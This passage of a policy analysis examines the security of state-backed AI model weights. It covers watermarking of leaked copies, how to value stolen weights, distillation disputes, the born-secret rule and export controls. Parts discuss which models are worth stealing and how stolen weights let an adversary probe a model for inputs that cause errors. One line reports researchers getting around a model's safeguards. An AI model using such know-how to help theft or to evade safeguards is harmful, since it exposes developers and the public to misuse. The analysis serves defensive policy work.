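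3. If a copy leaks, subtract the original weights from it. The average direction in which each group has moved gives back the recipient's number.

One user in the Mistral thread wondered whether the leaker had removed the watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral had shared a quantised version in the first place. Quantising rounds each parameter to a permitted value. This hides a tiny change in most parameters but pushes a few to the next value, so the average change can survive. If each change is 1% of the gap between permitted values, the typical rounding error is about 29 times larger. Averaging over N parameters divides that error by the square root of N, so with about 21,000 parameters per digit, a tiny fraction of a 70-billion-parameter model, the watermark is five times larger than the remaining error.

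Further training can blur a watermark, and two recipients who compare their copies can find where they differ. A watermark also identifies only an organisation unless each person gets a separate copy. In a shared checkpoint folder like OpenEuroLLM's, all readers open the same file, so a watermark cannot show which of them leaked it. Because the method works only after a leak, its main value is probably in deterring people who know their copy is marked.

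Access without download suits evaluators and anyone else who only wants to use the model. Researchers who need the weights, for example to retrain the model, can send a program to the controlled server and receive only its results. Someone has to check that the results don't contain the weights, and the researchers have to wait their turn. Many teams would sensibly decide this isn't worth the trouble for a model that will be public within weeks.

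Logging who opens or copies a checkpoint interferes least with joint work, since researchers can carry on as before. But each centre in a consortium keeps its own logs, so a person who takes one checkpoint from Finland, another from Italy and a third from Germany may look normal to all three. Somebody has to review the combined logs, and the members have to agree in advance who may do that, because the logs contain personal data about staff at other institutions.

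## Whether Apertus and other models behind the frontier are worth stealing

Weak security around a model matters much less if a thief would gain nothing by copying it. This is probably true of most state-backed models in late 2026, because their developers publish the weights and stronger models are free to download. Both reasons apply to Apertus, the Swiss public model. Exceptions include models trained on secret data, specialised models for biology or hacking, and any unpublished model that outperforms the best free one.

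### What the Apertus team published and how the model scores

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the first Apertus models in September 2025. The weights came with training checkpoints, the training code and the data preparation scripts, according to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026 and can also interpret images and sound. Its licence allows commercial use, according to CSCS (2026), but users have to accept a usage policy before downloading the model.

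An intruder who copied the finished weights from the Alps supercomputer would have a file that anyone can legally download in minutes. Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026).

Apertus would be a poor target even if its weights were secret. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the larger version of the model with other free models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The table gives some of the results in percent. All three models answered without first reasoning step by step.

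| Test | Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters | Gemma 4, 31 billion | Qwen3.5, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.1 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 64.0 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 70.3 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.8 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA (knowledge of Switzerland) | 69.8 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
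| TruthfulQA in several languages | 56.9 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Apertus did only slightly better, while Gemma 4 scored 72.1% with less than half as many parameters. Two other publicly funded models, EuroLLM's 22-billion-parameter model and Olmo 3.1, scored close to Apertus, at 32.1% and 35.3%. Apertus compares best with its competitors on multilingual tests.

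The comparison does not include the strongest open-weight model of late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its weights only on 4 November. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on a widely used index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

An engineer at Artificialy, a company that builds products on Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. That is one person's estimate, but Artificialy has no obvious reason to understate the model's ability. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the CSCS announcement that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

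A thief could still steal an unreleased version. Apertus 2 is due in 2027, but it would have to be far better than the current Apertus to give a thief anything that Kimi K3.1 Pro does not.

### A simple measure of what stolen weights are worth

The capability value of stolen weights is their lead over the best model the thief can already download, for as long as that lead lasts. If free models improve steadily, the lead shrinks at a constant rate until it reaches zero. The average lead is then half the initial one:

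value = ½ × points ahead at the time of the theft × months until a free model catches up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between the best open-weight and closed models in both points and time, using an index designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. A publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days earlier, so the gap was 31 points, or about three months.

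Suppose that free models now improve at the same pace, about 10 points a month. Someone who stole Claude Fable 5.2 would start 31 points ahead and lose the lead after three months:

½ × 31 points × 3 months = 46.5 point-months

The unit has no meaning by itself, but it allows a comparison between targets.

| Stolen model | Lead over the best free model | Points ahead at first | Value in point-months |
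|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model three months ahead of the public frontier | 6 months | 62 | 186 |
| The best public closed model | 3 months | 31 | 46.5 |
| A national model three months behind the frontier | None | 0 | 0 |
| A national model two years behind the frontier | None; it is 21 months behind | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the lead quadruples the value, because the thief is further ahead and stays ahead for longer. The unreleased model in the first row is hypothetical, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Both national models are worth nothing by this measure, even if their developers keep the weights secret.

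The value of the model three months behind depends heavily on how far the best free model trails the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. If that is right, the model would be one month ahead of the best free one and worth about 5 point-months. The gap may be larger on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score without making it more capable. With a nine-month gap and the same pace of improvement, a secret model three months behind the frontier would be worth 186 point-months. A model two years behind would be worth nothing under any of these estimates.

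The measure treats every point as equally useful, which is probably wrong. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. If a thief needs a task that only the newest models can do, a lead of a few points could be very valuable for a short time.

The best free model for a thief also depends on the thief's hardware. Kimi K3, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro builds, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter. Few people have a machine that can run it. For someone with a single small server, the alternative to a stolen model would be a smaller free one such as Gemma 4. Apertus compares poorly even with Gemma 4, since it is larger and weaker on most tests.

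A thief who can pay for Claude Fable 5.2 gains no capability by stealing it. A stolen copy would let the thief avoid its developer's filters and monitoring, but a free model offers the same privacy.

### Distillation as a cheaper route

A developer can often get some of a closed model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. Paganini (2026) points out in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* that the technique is legitimate and widely used. The Apertus team used it to help make Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models. The dispute is about companies that distil a model against the wishes of the competitor that made it.

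Collecting the answers can be cheap. The prices Willison gives imply that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $20 per million output tokens. Ten billion tokens would cost about $200,000, not counting the questions or the training. RAND assumes that a crime syndicate could spend up to $1 million on a single operation, which might fail.

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed the American models each company had targeted since late 2024 and described how the companies had disguised their requests. CyberScoop reported that the companies had used billions of tokens in millions of exchanges. The agencies called distillation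 "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

When a White House memo made a similar accusation of "industrial-scale" distillation in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3 was not a distilled copy and improved mainly because of Moonshot's own new architecture, 佘 (2026) reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. 佘 added that Moonshot had managed to release the stronger K3.1 Pro after American companies tightened their defences.

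The release of K3.1 Pro is evidence against the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. It is weaker evidence that Moonshot did not distil at all, since the company could have collected answers before the defences improved. Moonshot could also have designed its own architecture and still trained on a competitor's answers, so its explanation and part of the accusation could both be true. The American companies' access logs would help settle this, but outsiders can't check them.

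Distillation has several limits that stealing the weights does not:

- It transfers only abilities that show up in the answers, so the developer has to know what to ask. A company can also hide its model's detailed reasoning, which is often the most useful part to learn from.
- The developer needs a capable model of its own and enough chips to train it.
- Nobody can distil a model that its developer keeps entirely private, or one on a classified network they can't reach.
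- The result is a different model, so it gives only indirect evidence about the original's weaknesses.

The abilities may also not last. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued this in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). As detection improves, a developer that relies on distillation could lose its source of new answers. 佘 writes that distillation helps a company follow the leaders but not overtake them.

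Blocking distillation could make theft more attractive. If the agencies are right about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation, effective defences would slow the development of the best open-weight models and widen the gap between them and the best closed models. A six-month gap would make the best public closed model worth four times as much to a thief as a three-month gap does. American companies and any laboratory that holds a copy of their weights would then need to protect them better.

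### Models that are worth stealing despite a low score

A model far behind the frontier can still contain private information. The canton of Ticino uses a version of the smaller Apertus model that Artificialy adapted for it, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The canton's migration office, which works with personal documents in several languages, benefits most. If a government adapted a public model using real case files, the adapted weights could expose those files.

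The Apertus team reduced this risk with a training method called Goldfish. Training normally corrects a model's prediction of every token in a passage. Goldfish skips some tokens, so the model never properly learns to produce the whole passage in order. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this strongly suppressed word-for-word recall even when the model had seen a text 128 times.

Other developers could use the method on confidential data, but it protects exact wording better than facts. A model might learn a patient's diagnosis or a property of a weapons material and state it in different words. For a model trained on weapons research, that could make the weights dangerous if they were stolen.

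Specialised models need a separate comparison, because an index of general ability can hide a large lead in one field. Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and reduced this ability before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes this as unusual for a model launch. The best free model is therefore weaker at hacking than its general score suggests, and a secret model built for cyber operations could have a lead of more than three months. The reduction may not last, because anyone with the weights can try to retrain the model.

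A small lead could matter more in biology than in most other fields. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A specialised model on a university cluster may have no such safeguards. General-purpose national models are a smaller concern. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, the base version of Apertus 1.5 scored 55.9% and the free Qwen3.5 scored 70.0%.

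An unpublished training method can be worth more than the model it produced. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief with many chips could therefore take a method from a small public project and apply it to a much larger model. Weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, but documents, code and conversations with staff are more direct sources. A thief would not gain any secret methods from Apertus either, because its developers published the changes they made, which improved training efficiency by 30% to 40% in small-scale tests.

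An enemy may also want to study a model because an army or government uses it. With the weights, the enemy can test millions of inputs on its own machines without alerting anyone. It can also calculate how each small change to an input affects the output, which makes it much easier to find inputs that cause mistakes. For example, it might learn how to word a document so that an intelligence service's model leaves it out of a summary. The value of such a theft depends much more on what the government uses the model for than on how the model ranks among free ones.

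Publication makes this kind of study easier. An enemy that knows a system is built on Apertus can look for weaknesses in the public version, and many of those will probably also work on the adapted one. Outside researchers can find and report the same weaknesses, so publication also helps the defender. A government can keep its adapted weights and instructions secret whether or not the base model is public.

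A public laboratory may also hold a frontier model that belongs to a company, as Los Alamos does on Venado. That copy is worth as much to a thief as the company's copy, however weak the laboratory's own models are.

### Whether the value could rise faster than the security

There is a good case that state-backed models are poor targets for theft. Their developers have mostly published the weights, and the models that Xu and colleagues tested are far behind the best free ones. Closing the gap would take more training, computing and money, and Ibrahim reports that Apertus already uses a significant share of the available public computing. A developer that spends heavily on protecting a model it will soon give away has less to spend on improving it. Shared folders and open accounts can therefore be sensible for a project like this, though they would be reckless for a secret frontier model.

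One reason for concern is that a model's value to a thief can rise suddenly. It is zero until the model overtakes the best free one, then grows with the square of the lead, so one well-funded training run could be enough to make a model worth stealing. South Korea's target of 95% of the leading models' performance would mean a score of about 350 on Raschka's index, 13 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the developers kept such a model secret, it would be worth about 8 point-months, roughly a sixth as much as Claude Fable 5.2. With a three-month lead over the best free model, it would be worth as much as Claude Fable 5.2 is now.

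Some public developers are also moving into fields where general scores matter less. The Swiss initiative is exploring models for law, climate, health and education, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). These models may remain fully open, but health and legal work often involves confidential records.

The value of national models also depends on whether companies such as Moonshot keep publishing their best weights. If no stronger free model appeared after December 2026, a national model two years behind the frontier and improving at the frontier's pace would overtake Kimi K3.1 Pro after 21 months.

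Security may be slower to change. A consortium that has always shared its checkpoints would have to separate accounts, limit downloads and perhaps move to another machine before training started, because a checkpoint can become valuable well before the model is finished. After its intrusion, AIST took nearly two months to fully restore its internet connection, even though it was repairing existing systems rather than changing how people worked.

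The evidence supports the first view for general-purpose models, such as Apertus, that their developers intend to publish. Concern is better justified for projects that plan to keep their weights closed or to train on confidential data. Few such projects are publicly known, although secret ones would be hard to count.

Release plans would be the most useful evidence on whether this is changing. If the Swiss team publishes Apertus 2 and South Korea publishes the models from its planned frontier programme, thieves will have little reason to steal either, except before release. If South Korea keeps its models closed, the next step is to compare them with the best free model on private tests. A specialised model needs the same comparison within its own field, including tests of dangerous abilities.

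The dates of security improvements would also help show whether security is keeping up with the rising value of the weights. A developer that restricts access to checkpoints before it trains a closed model is keeping up. If it waits until the model has done well on benchmarks, the weights may already have been exposed for months.

Intruders' behaviour would be more direct evidence. ANU, AIST and RIKEN have not reported that their intruders looked for model files. If investigators found that an intruder at a public institute had searched for and copied unreleased checkpoints, that would be strong evidence that someone already considers these models worth stealing.

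## Secrecy law and model weights: the "born secret" rule

A model trained on nuclear weapons research could be worth stealing even if it scored badly on general tests. In the United States, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, whether or not that person works for the government. Lawyers call this the "born secret" or "born classified" rule. It probably applies to weights from which someone could recover weapons secrets, but there is no similar rule for dangerous biology, hacking or AI itself. In those fields an official has to decide to classify the information, and can do so only if the government owns, produced or controls it, which excludes most university and company models. When the US government restricted two frontier models in June 2026, it used export law rather than classification, and withdrew the order after 18 days.

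### The Atomic Energy Acts and Restricted Data

The US Army developed the first atomic bombs in strict secrecy. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress transferred the work to a civilian commission but kept the wartime controls on information, according to *Security Classification of Information*. The act named the protected information Restricted Data. A second act, in 1954, opened nuclear power to private companies and kept the category, which covers all data on three subjects:

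- how to design, make or use atomic weapons
- how to produce special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium
- how to use that material to produce energy

Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies it or moves it to another. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data or how. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work, according to *AI “Born Secret”?* (Zhang and Henderson).

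Someone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. Someone who only had reason to believe the data would be used that way faces up to ten years. The government can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance, as it did in 1979.

### *United States v. Progressive*

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details in a draft article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had based the article on interviews and public sources. Officials replied that parts of the draft were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

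Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication the next day. On 26 March, after failing to get both sides to accept mediation, he issued a preliminary injunction. In his ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he accepted that some of Morland's information was already public. But he found that the article also contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public, and that Morland had needed skill to pick out and combine the relevant facts.

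Warren doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, since that takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it might save a medium-sized country time, when only five countries had the weapon. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom but that a later court could correct the error, whereas nobody could undo a nuclear war that publication might contribute to.

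Warren also had to explain why the case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish in 1971. He wrote that those documents were at least three years old and that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. Most importantly, no specific statute had banned their publication, whereas the Atomic Energy Act banned the disclosure of Restricted Data.

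The injunction lasted only until other people published the same ideas. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's second *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* ruling (1979), the magazine asked Warren to lift it, arguing that the article's three key concepts were already public. He refused. Researchers had meanwhile found a revealing weapons report on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, because officials had declassified it by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter in which a computer programmer described the concepts, and the government dropped the case the next day.

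The court orders kept the article out of print for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. *The Secret That Exploded*, from Today in Civil Liberties History, notes that the article appeared in the November issue and that independent experts argued it contained no secret.

Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether the born secret rule can lawfully stop private citizens from publishing their own work. Warren's ruling does not bind other judges, but it is still the best available guide to how a court might treat a language model. Part of his reasoning fits a model better than it fitted Morland's article, because a model combines public facts on a far larger scale than Morland did and its user can ask follow-up questions.

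### How ordinary classification differs

Most other American secrets are classified under executive orders, mainly one from 2009. An authorized official must decide that the information falls into one of several listed categories and that its release could cause damage to national security that the official can identify or describe.

| | Restricted Data | Ordinary classification |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Executive Order 13526 |
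| Subjects | Nuclear weapons, and the production and use of nuclear material | Military plans, intelligence, foreign relations, science related to national security and several others |
| When secrecy starts | When someone creates the information | When an authorised official decides |
| Private work done without government help | Covered, if the rule is constitutional | Not covered |
| When secrecy ends | When the government declassifies the data | On a date or event that the official sets, or by an earlier decision |

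An official can also classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something that qualifies as secret. This resembles Warren's reasoning about Morland's article, but the rule applies only to the government's own information. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security, so they could not use it to classify every model that a national laboratory builds.

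### Four models under the two systems

| Model | Is it Restricted Data? | Could an official classify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory model trained on public data | No, unless it can work out weapons secrets that are not public | Yes, with a national security reason |
| Laboratory model trained on Restricted Data | Probably, if anyone could recover the data | Yes, for any other secrets in it |
| Company's weights hosted at a laboratory | No, unless the laboratory trains its copy on Restricted Data | Doubtful for the original; yes for a version adapted with secret data |
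| University model built with a grant | No, unless it contains nuclear weapons secrets | Usually not |

An early AuroraGPT trained entirely on public text would be an example of the first model. Argonne builds its models under a government contract, so the government has enough control to classify them. But the government would still need a reason, and it would hardly have one for a general scientific assistant that is weaker than free models.

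A laboratory that trained a model on Restricted Data would almost certainly keep the weights on a classified network with the data. The legal question would arise later, if the laboratory wanted to share the model with a university or run it on an unclassified computer, because someone would then have to establish that no secret could be recovered from the model.

OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos illustrates the third case. OpenAI made the model and owns it, and hosting a copy at the laboratory doesn't give the government authority over the company's other copies. In practice, the laboratory's copy is much harder to take out than it was to bring in, because staff normally have to treat any drive that has been connected to a classified computer as classified until someone reviews it. If the laboratories trained o3 further on weapons data, OpenAI could probably get the improved version back only through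 employees with clearances and on an approved system.

A university usually owns what it produces under a research grant. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government should also leave the results of basic university research unrestricted unless it classifies them. A university in the Genesis Mission could therefore build an enzyme-design model that has dangerous uses but falls under neither system. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that federal rules clearly apply to federally funded research, but that similar platforms built by universities or companies outside federal systems might escape federal oversight altogether.

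The born secret rule poorly suits the specialised models that most need protection. It can apply to a student's crude nuclear bomb design as soon as the design is created, but not to a model that helps someone modify a virus, even though the virus might be easier to make than the bomb.

### Whether weights contain the secrets in their training data

Researchers have extracted exact passages of training text from trained models, even though no single number in a weight file corresponds to a sentence of that text.

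In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 matched the training data. Some contained people's names, addresses and telephone numbers, and some appeared in only one training document. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT for about $200. They asked it to repeat one word forever, and after a while it began to produce training text instead. Simpler tests had made ChatGPT appear to have memorised very little.

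John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models built like GPT can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that comes to:

7 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 25 billion bits, or about 3.2 gigabytes.

The 7-billion-parameter AuroraGPT was apparently trained on 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 8 terabytes of text, so it cannot have memorised more than a small part of it. But its capacity of 3.2 gigabytes is four times the size of the weapons files that Wen Ho Lee copied. A model this small could in principle memorise a secret collection as large as Lee's, especially if its developers repeated the collection many times during training.

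Zhang and Henderson suggest that weights might be born secret if they contain nuclear information that people can retrieve. They think the rule may apply differently to a closed model whose developer can filter its answers, where perhaps only an answer that revealed a secret would be Restricted Data. This distinction makes sense for a public chatbot but is much less useful for preventing theft, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filter.

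Zhang and Henderson also raise the possibility that only the weights that encode the nuclear information would be secret. That would be hard to apply, since a model can store one fact across many weights that it also uses for other things. In practice, a laboratory would have to protect the whole file.

Testing also cannot fully settle whether a model contains secrets. Extracting a secret proves the model contains it, but after a failed attempt, someone with a better method may still succeed, as happened with ChatGPT. A training method like the one used for Apertus can prevent word-for-word recall and still leave the facts in the model. A cautious laboratory would therefore treat every model trained on Restricted Data as Restricted Data, even though some may have retained almost nothing secret.

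A model trained only on public text might put together a weapons concept that nobody has published. Its developer would probably not realise the concept was secret, because the list of what is secret is classified, and only people with clearances could check. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a testing process, partly because small developers lack the informal contacts that the largest companies have with officials.

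A developer's own statements could also count against it. Warren seems to have inferred from the harmfulness of the information that the magazine had "reason to believe" its article would do harm. A company that has publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models would find it even harder to claim ignorance. If courts followed this reasoning, companies would have less incentive to test for such risks and publish the results.

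### Invention secrecy and US export controls

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security, even when a private inventor paid for all the work. Secrecy orders last a year at a time, and several thousand have been in force in recent years. The House Committee on Government Operations examined this power alongside Restricted Data and cryptography in a report to the 96th Congress (1979–1981). The act does little to protect weights because developers don't patent weight files. It could cover a new training method, but only if the developer applied for a patent.

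Export controls restrict who may receive a technology without making it secret. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export, so the controls affect laboratories and universities with international staff.

In January 2025 the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Published weights were exempt, as *The Open Weight Paradox* explains. The rule would not have affected Apertus even if its developers had been American and had kept it secret, because its training took about a sixteenth of that amount. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related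 to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A year later, the law firm Mayer Brown described the government's position as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

The government then went further than the abandoned rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign citizen access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order, which also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, reportedly followed warnings that researchers had got around the models' safeguards and reached their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

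On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos restriction. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown noted that the department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued. The withdrawal may leave the underlying legal question open, as happened after the *Progressive* case.

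If a similar order covered a model at a national laboratory or in an international consortium, foreign researchers could suddenly lose access. But the June order concerned misuse of a service Anthropic sold, and it did not require the company to guard the weights better. Export controls can add a criminal charge against an insider who sends weights abroad, but they don't make the weights harder to copy.

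### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exporting core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also ban exporting AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Other listed technologies would need an export licence.

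The ban on models trained on sensitive data is the closest parallel to the born secret rule, because a model's status would depend on its training data. Officials wouldn't have to prove that anyone could extract that data from the model, but the ban would also cover models that had memorised nothing important. A Chinese state laboratory would need good records of its training data to know which rule applied.

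The draft excludes technology that developers have already made public. It also excludes use through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In this respect it is narrower than the American order of June, which treated access to a model as an export. Companies had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-affiliated account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the public consultation, so the draft evidently did not stop open releases.

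### Proposals to classify frontier weights

No bill or executive order to classify frontier weights in general appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have given the idea more attention. Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for a new agency with power over AI, and argue that such authority must come from Congress. They expect courts to see the classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published.

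The government has instead kept its rules for testing models secret. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new frontier models, and officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and describes the arrangement as licensing in practice. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Most publicly funded American models would therefore be exempt, because their developers publish the weights.

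### What classification would change

Classification would probably reduce the number of people who can copy a model, because each would need a clearance and a work-related reason for access. That would lower the risk of an insider leak, but a developer can restrict access just as tightly without a secrecy law.

Heavier penalties might deter some insiders. The espionage case against Linwei Ding failed for lack of evidence about his intent and knowledge. A prosecutor under the Atomic Energy Act could instead rely on "reason to believe", a standard that Judge Warren interpreted broadly. But the threat of a life sentence did not stop Wen Ho Lee from copying weapons files, and it would be even less likely to deter a foreign intelligence officer whom American police cannot arrest.

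The harm to research would depend on the model. A weapons laboratory already works with cleared staff on isolated computers, so classifying one more model would change little. At Argonne or a university, classification would exclude most foreign colleagues and prevent outsiders from repeating experiments. Fewer independent researchers could look for dangerous abilities or hidden faults. Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, argued in 1979 that the country's security depended on informed public debate, not on secrecy. Warren replied that the public did not need the technical details of a bomb for that debate. His answer is less convincing for AI models, because outside testers often need access to a model to check its developer's claims.

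The constitutional objections apply mainly to models that the government doesn't own, since it can keep its own weights secret much as it does its own documents. A ban on publishing private weights would raise the question of whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they mostly aren't, because weights work as instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Another article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of human expression.

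Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for an answer. This is sensible because a court could take years to decide. A government that tried to stop a publication now would also lack the specific statute that Warren relied on, unless the weights contained nuclear secrets. Warren wrote that he could have issued his injunction without the statute, but other judges might disagree.

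Even a valid classification order would not secure the machine that holds the weights. Anyone with unrestricted access could copy them easily, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out. The main practical benefit of classification is probably its compulsory rules on storage, networks and inspections. The rules work only if staff follow them, and in 2006 inspectors found open ports on classified computers at Los Alamos. Most universities have no classified network, so if a model of theirs became classified, they would have to move it to an approved site or stop working on it. Someone would still have to find every copy their partners had already downloaded.

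## Judging a state-backed developer's security from public evidence

Inspectors can demand to see how a classified laboratory stores its secrets, but few outsiders have that power over a university consortium or a national AI startup. A funder or partner therefore usually has to judge the developer's security from public documents. Those documents can support a rough range on RAND's scale of security levels, but rarely a single level. Before November 2026, RIKEN had published enough for a careful reader to place Fugaku at SL2 or lower and to suspect that its public web services were a weak point, but the reader could not have known how the intruder would get from a web page to the management network.

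### The procedure

1. List every site that holds a usable copy of the weights, including backups, test servers, partners and cloud providers. Leave out models that anyone can download.
2. Collect the public documents about each site and note their dates.
3. Rank the documents by how hard they would be to fake.
4. Give each site a range on RAND's scale. The developer's range is that of its weakest site.
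5. State how confident the judgement is, and name the missing facts that would change it most.

In the fourth step, evidence that a security measure is missing counts for more than evidence that one is in place. The levels are cumulative, so one missing measure can lower the top of the range, but raising the bottom to a given level requires evidence of every measure at that level. If a centre's manual lets users log in with only a password, the centre probably does not fully meet SL1, however much it has spent on other equipment.

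Confidence in a security assessment depends on how many sites the evidence covers, how old it is and whether independent sources agree. A site with no public evidence should stay in the assessment as unknown, because it may be the least secure.

### Ranking the evidence

The ranking depends mainly on how much a false statement would harm the organisation that made it. An admission of weakness is usually more credible than a claim of strength, because few organisations would invent a fault in their own security.

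| Evidence, strongest first | Why it is credible | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Outsiders examined the systems and have a reputation to lose | Sites the auditors did not visit; later changes |
| Incident report | It describes a real failure, often under a legal duty | Systems the intruder left alone; causes not yet understood |
| Certificate such as ISO 27001 | An outside body checks the organisation every year | Anything outside the certificate's scope |
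| Procurement notice | The buyer is committing money | Whether anyone installed the product properly |
| User manual | Users could not log in if the instructions were wrong | Internal systems that users never see |
| Job advertisement | The employer has to pay whoever it hires | Whether the post is new or has stood empty for a year |
| Published security policy | Managers can discipline staff who ignore it | Whether staff follow it |
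| General assurance | The organisation would be embarrassed if it proved false | Nearly everything |

Even the strongest kinds need care. RIKEN's first incident report pointed to a software flaw, and RIKEN corrected this less than three weeks later.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, an organisation has to identify its risks, choose measures against them, compare those measures with the standard's list of 93, and justify leaving out any on the list. An outside body audits the organisation, checks it again every year and reassesses it fully after three years.

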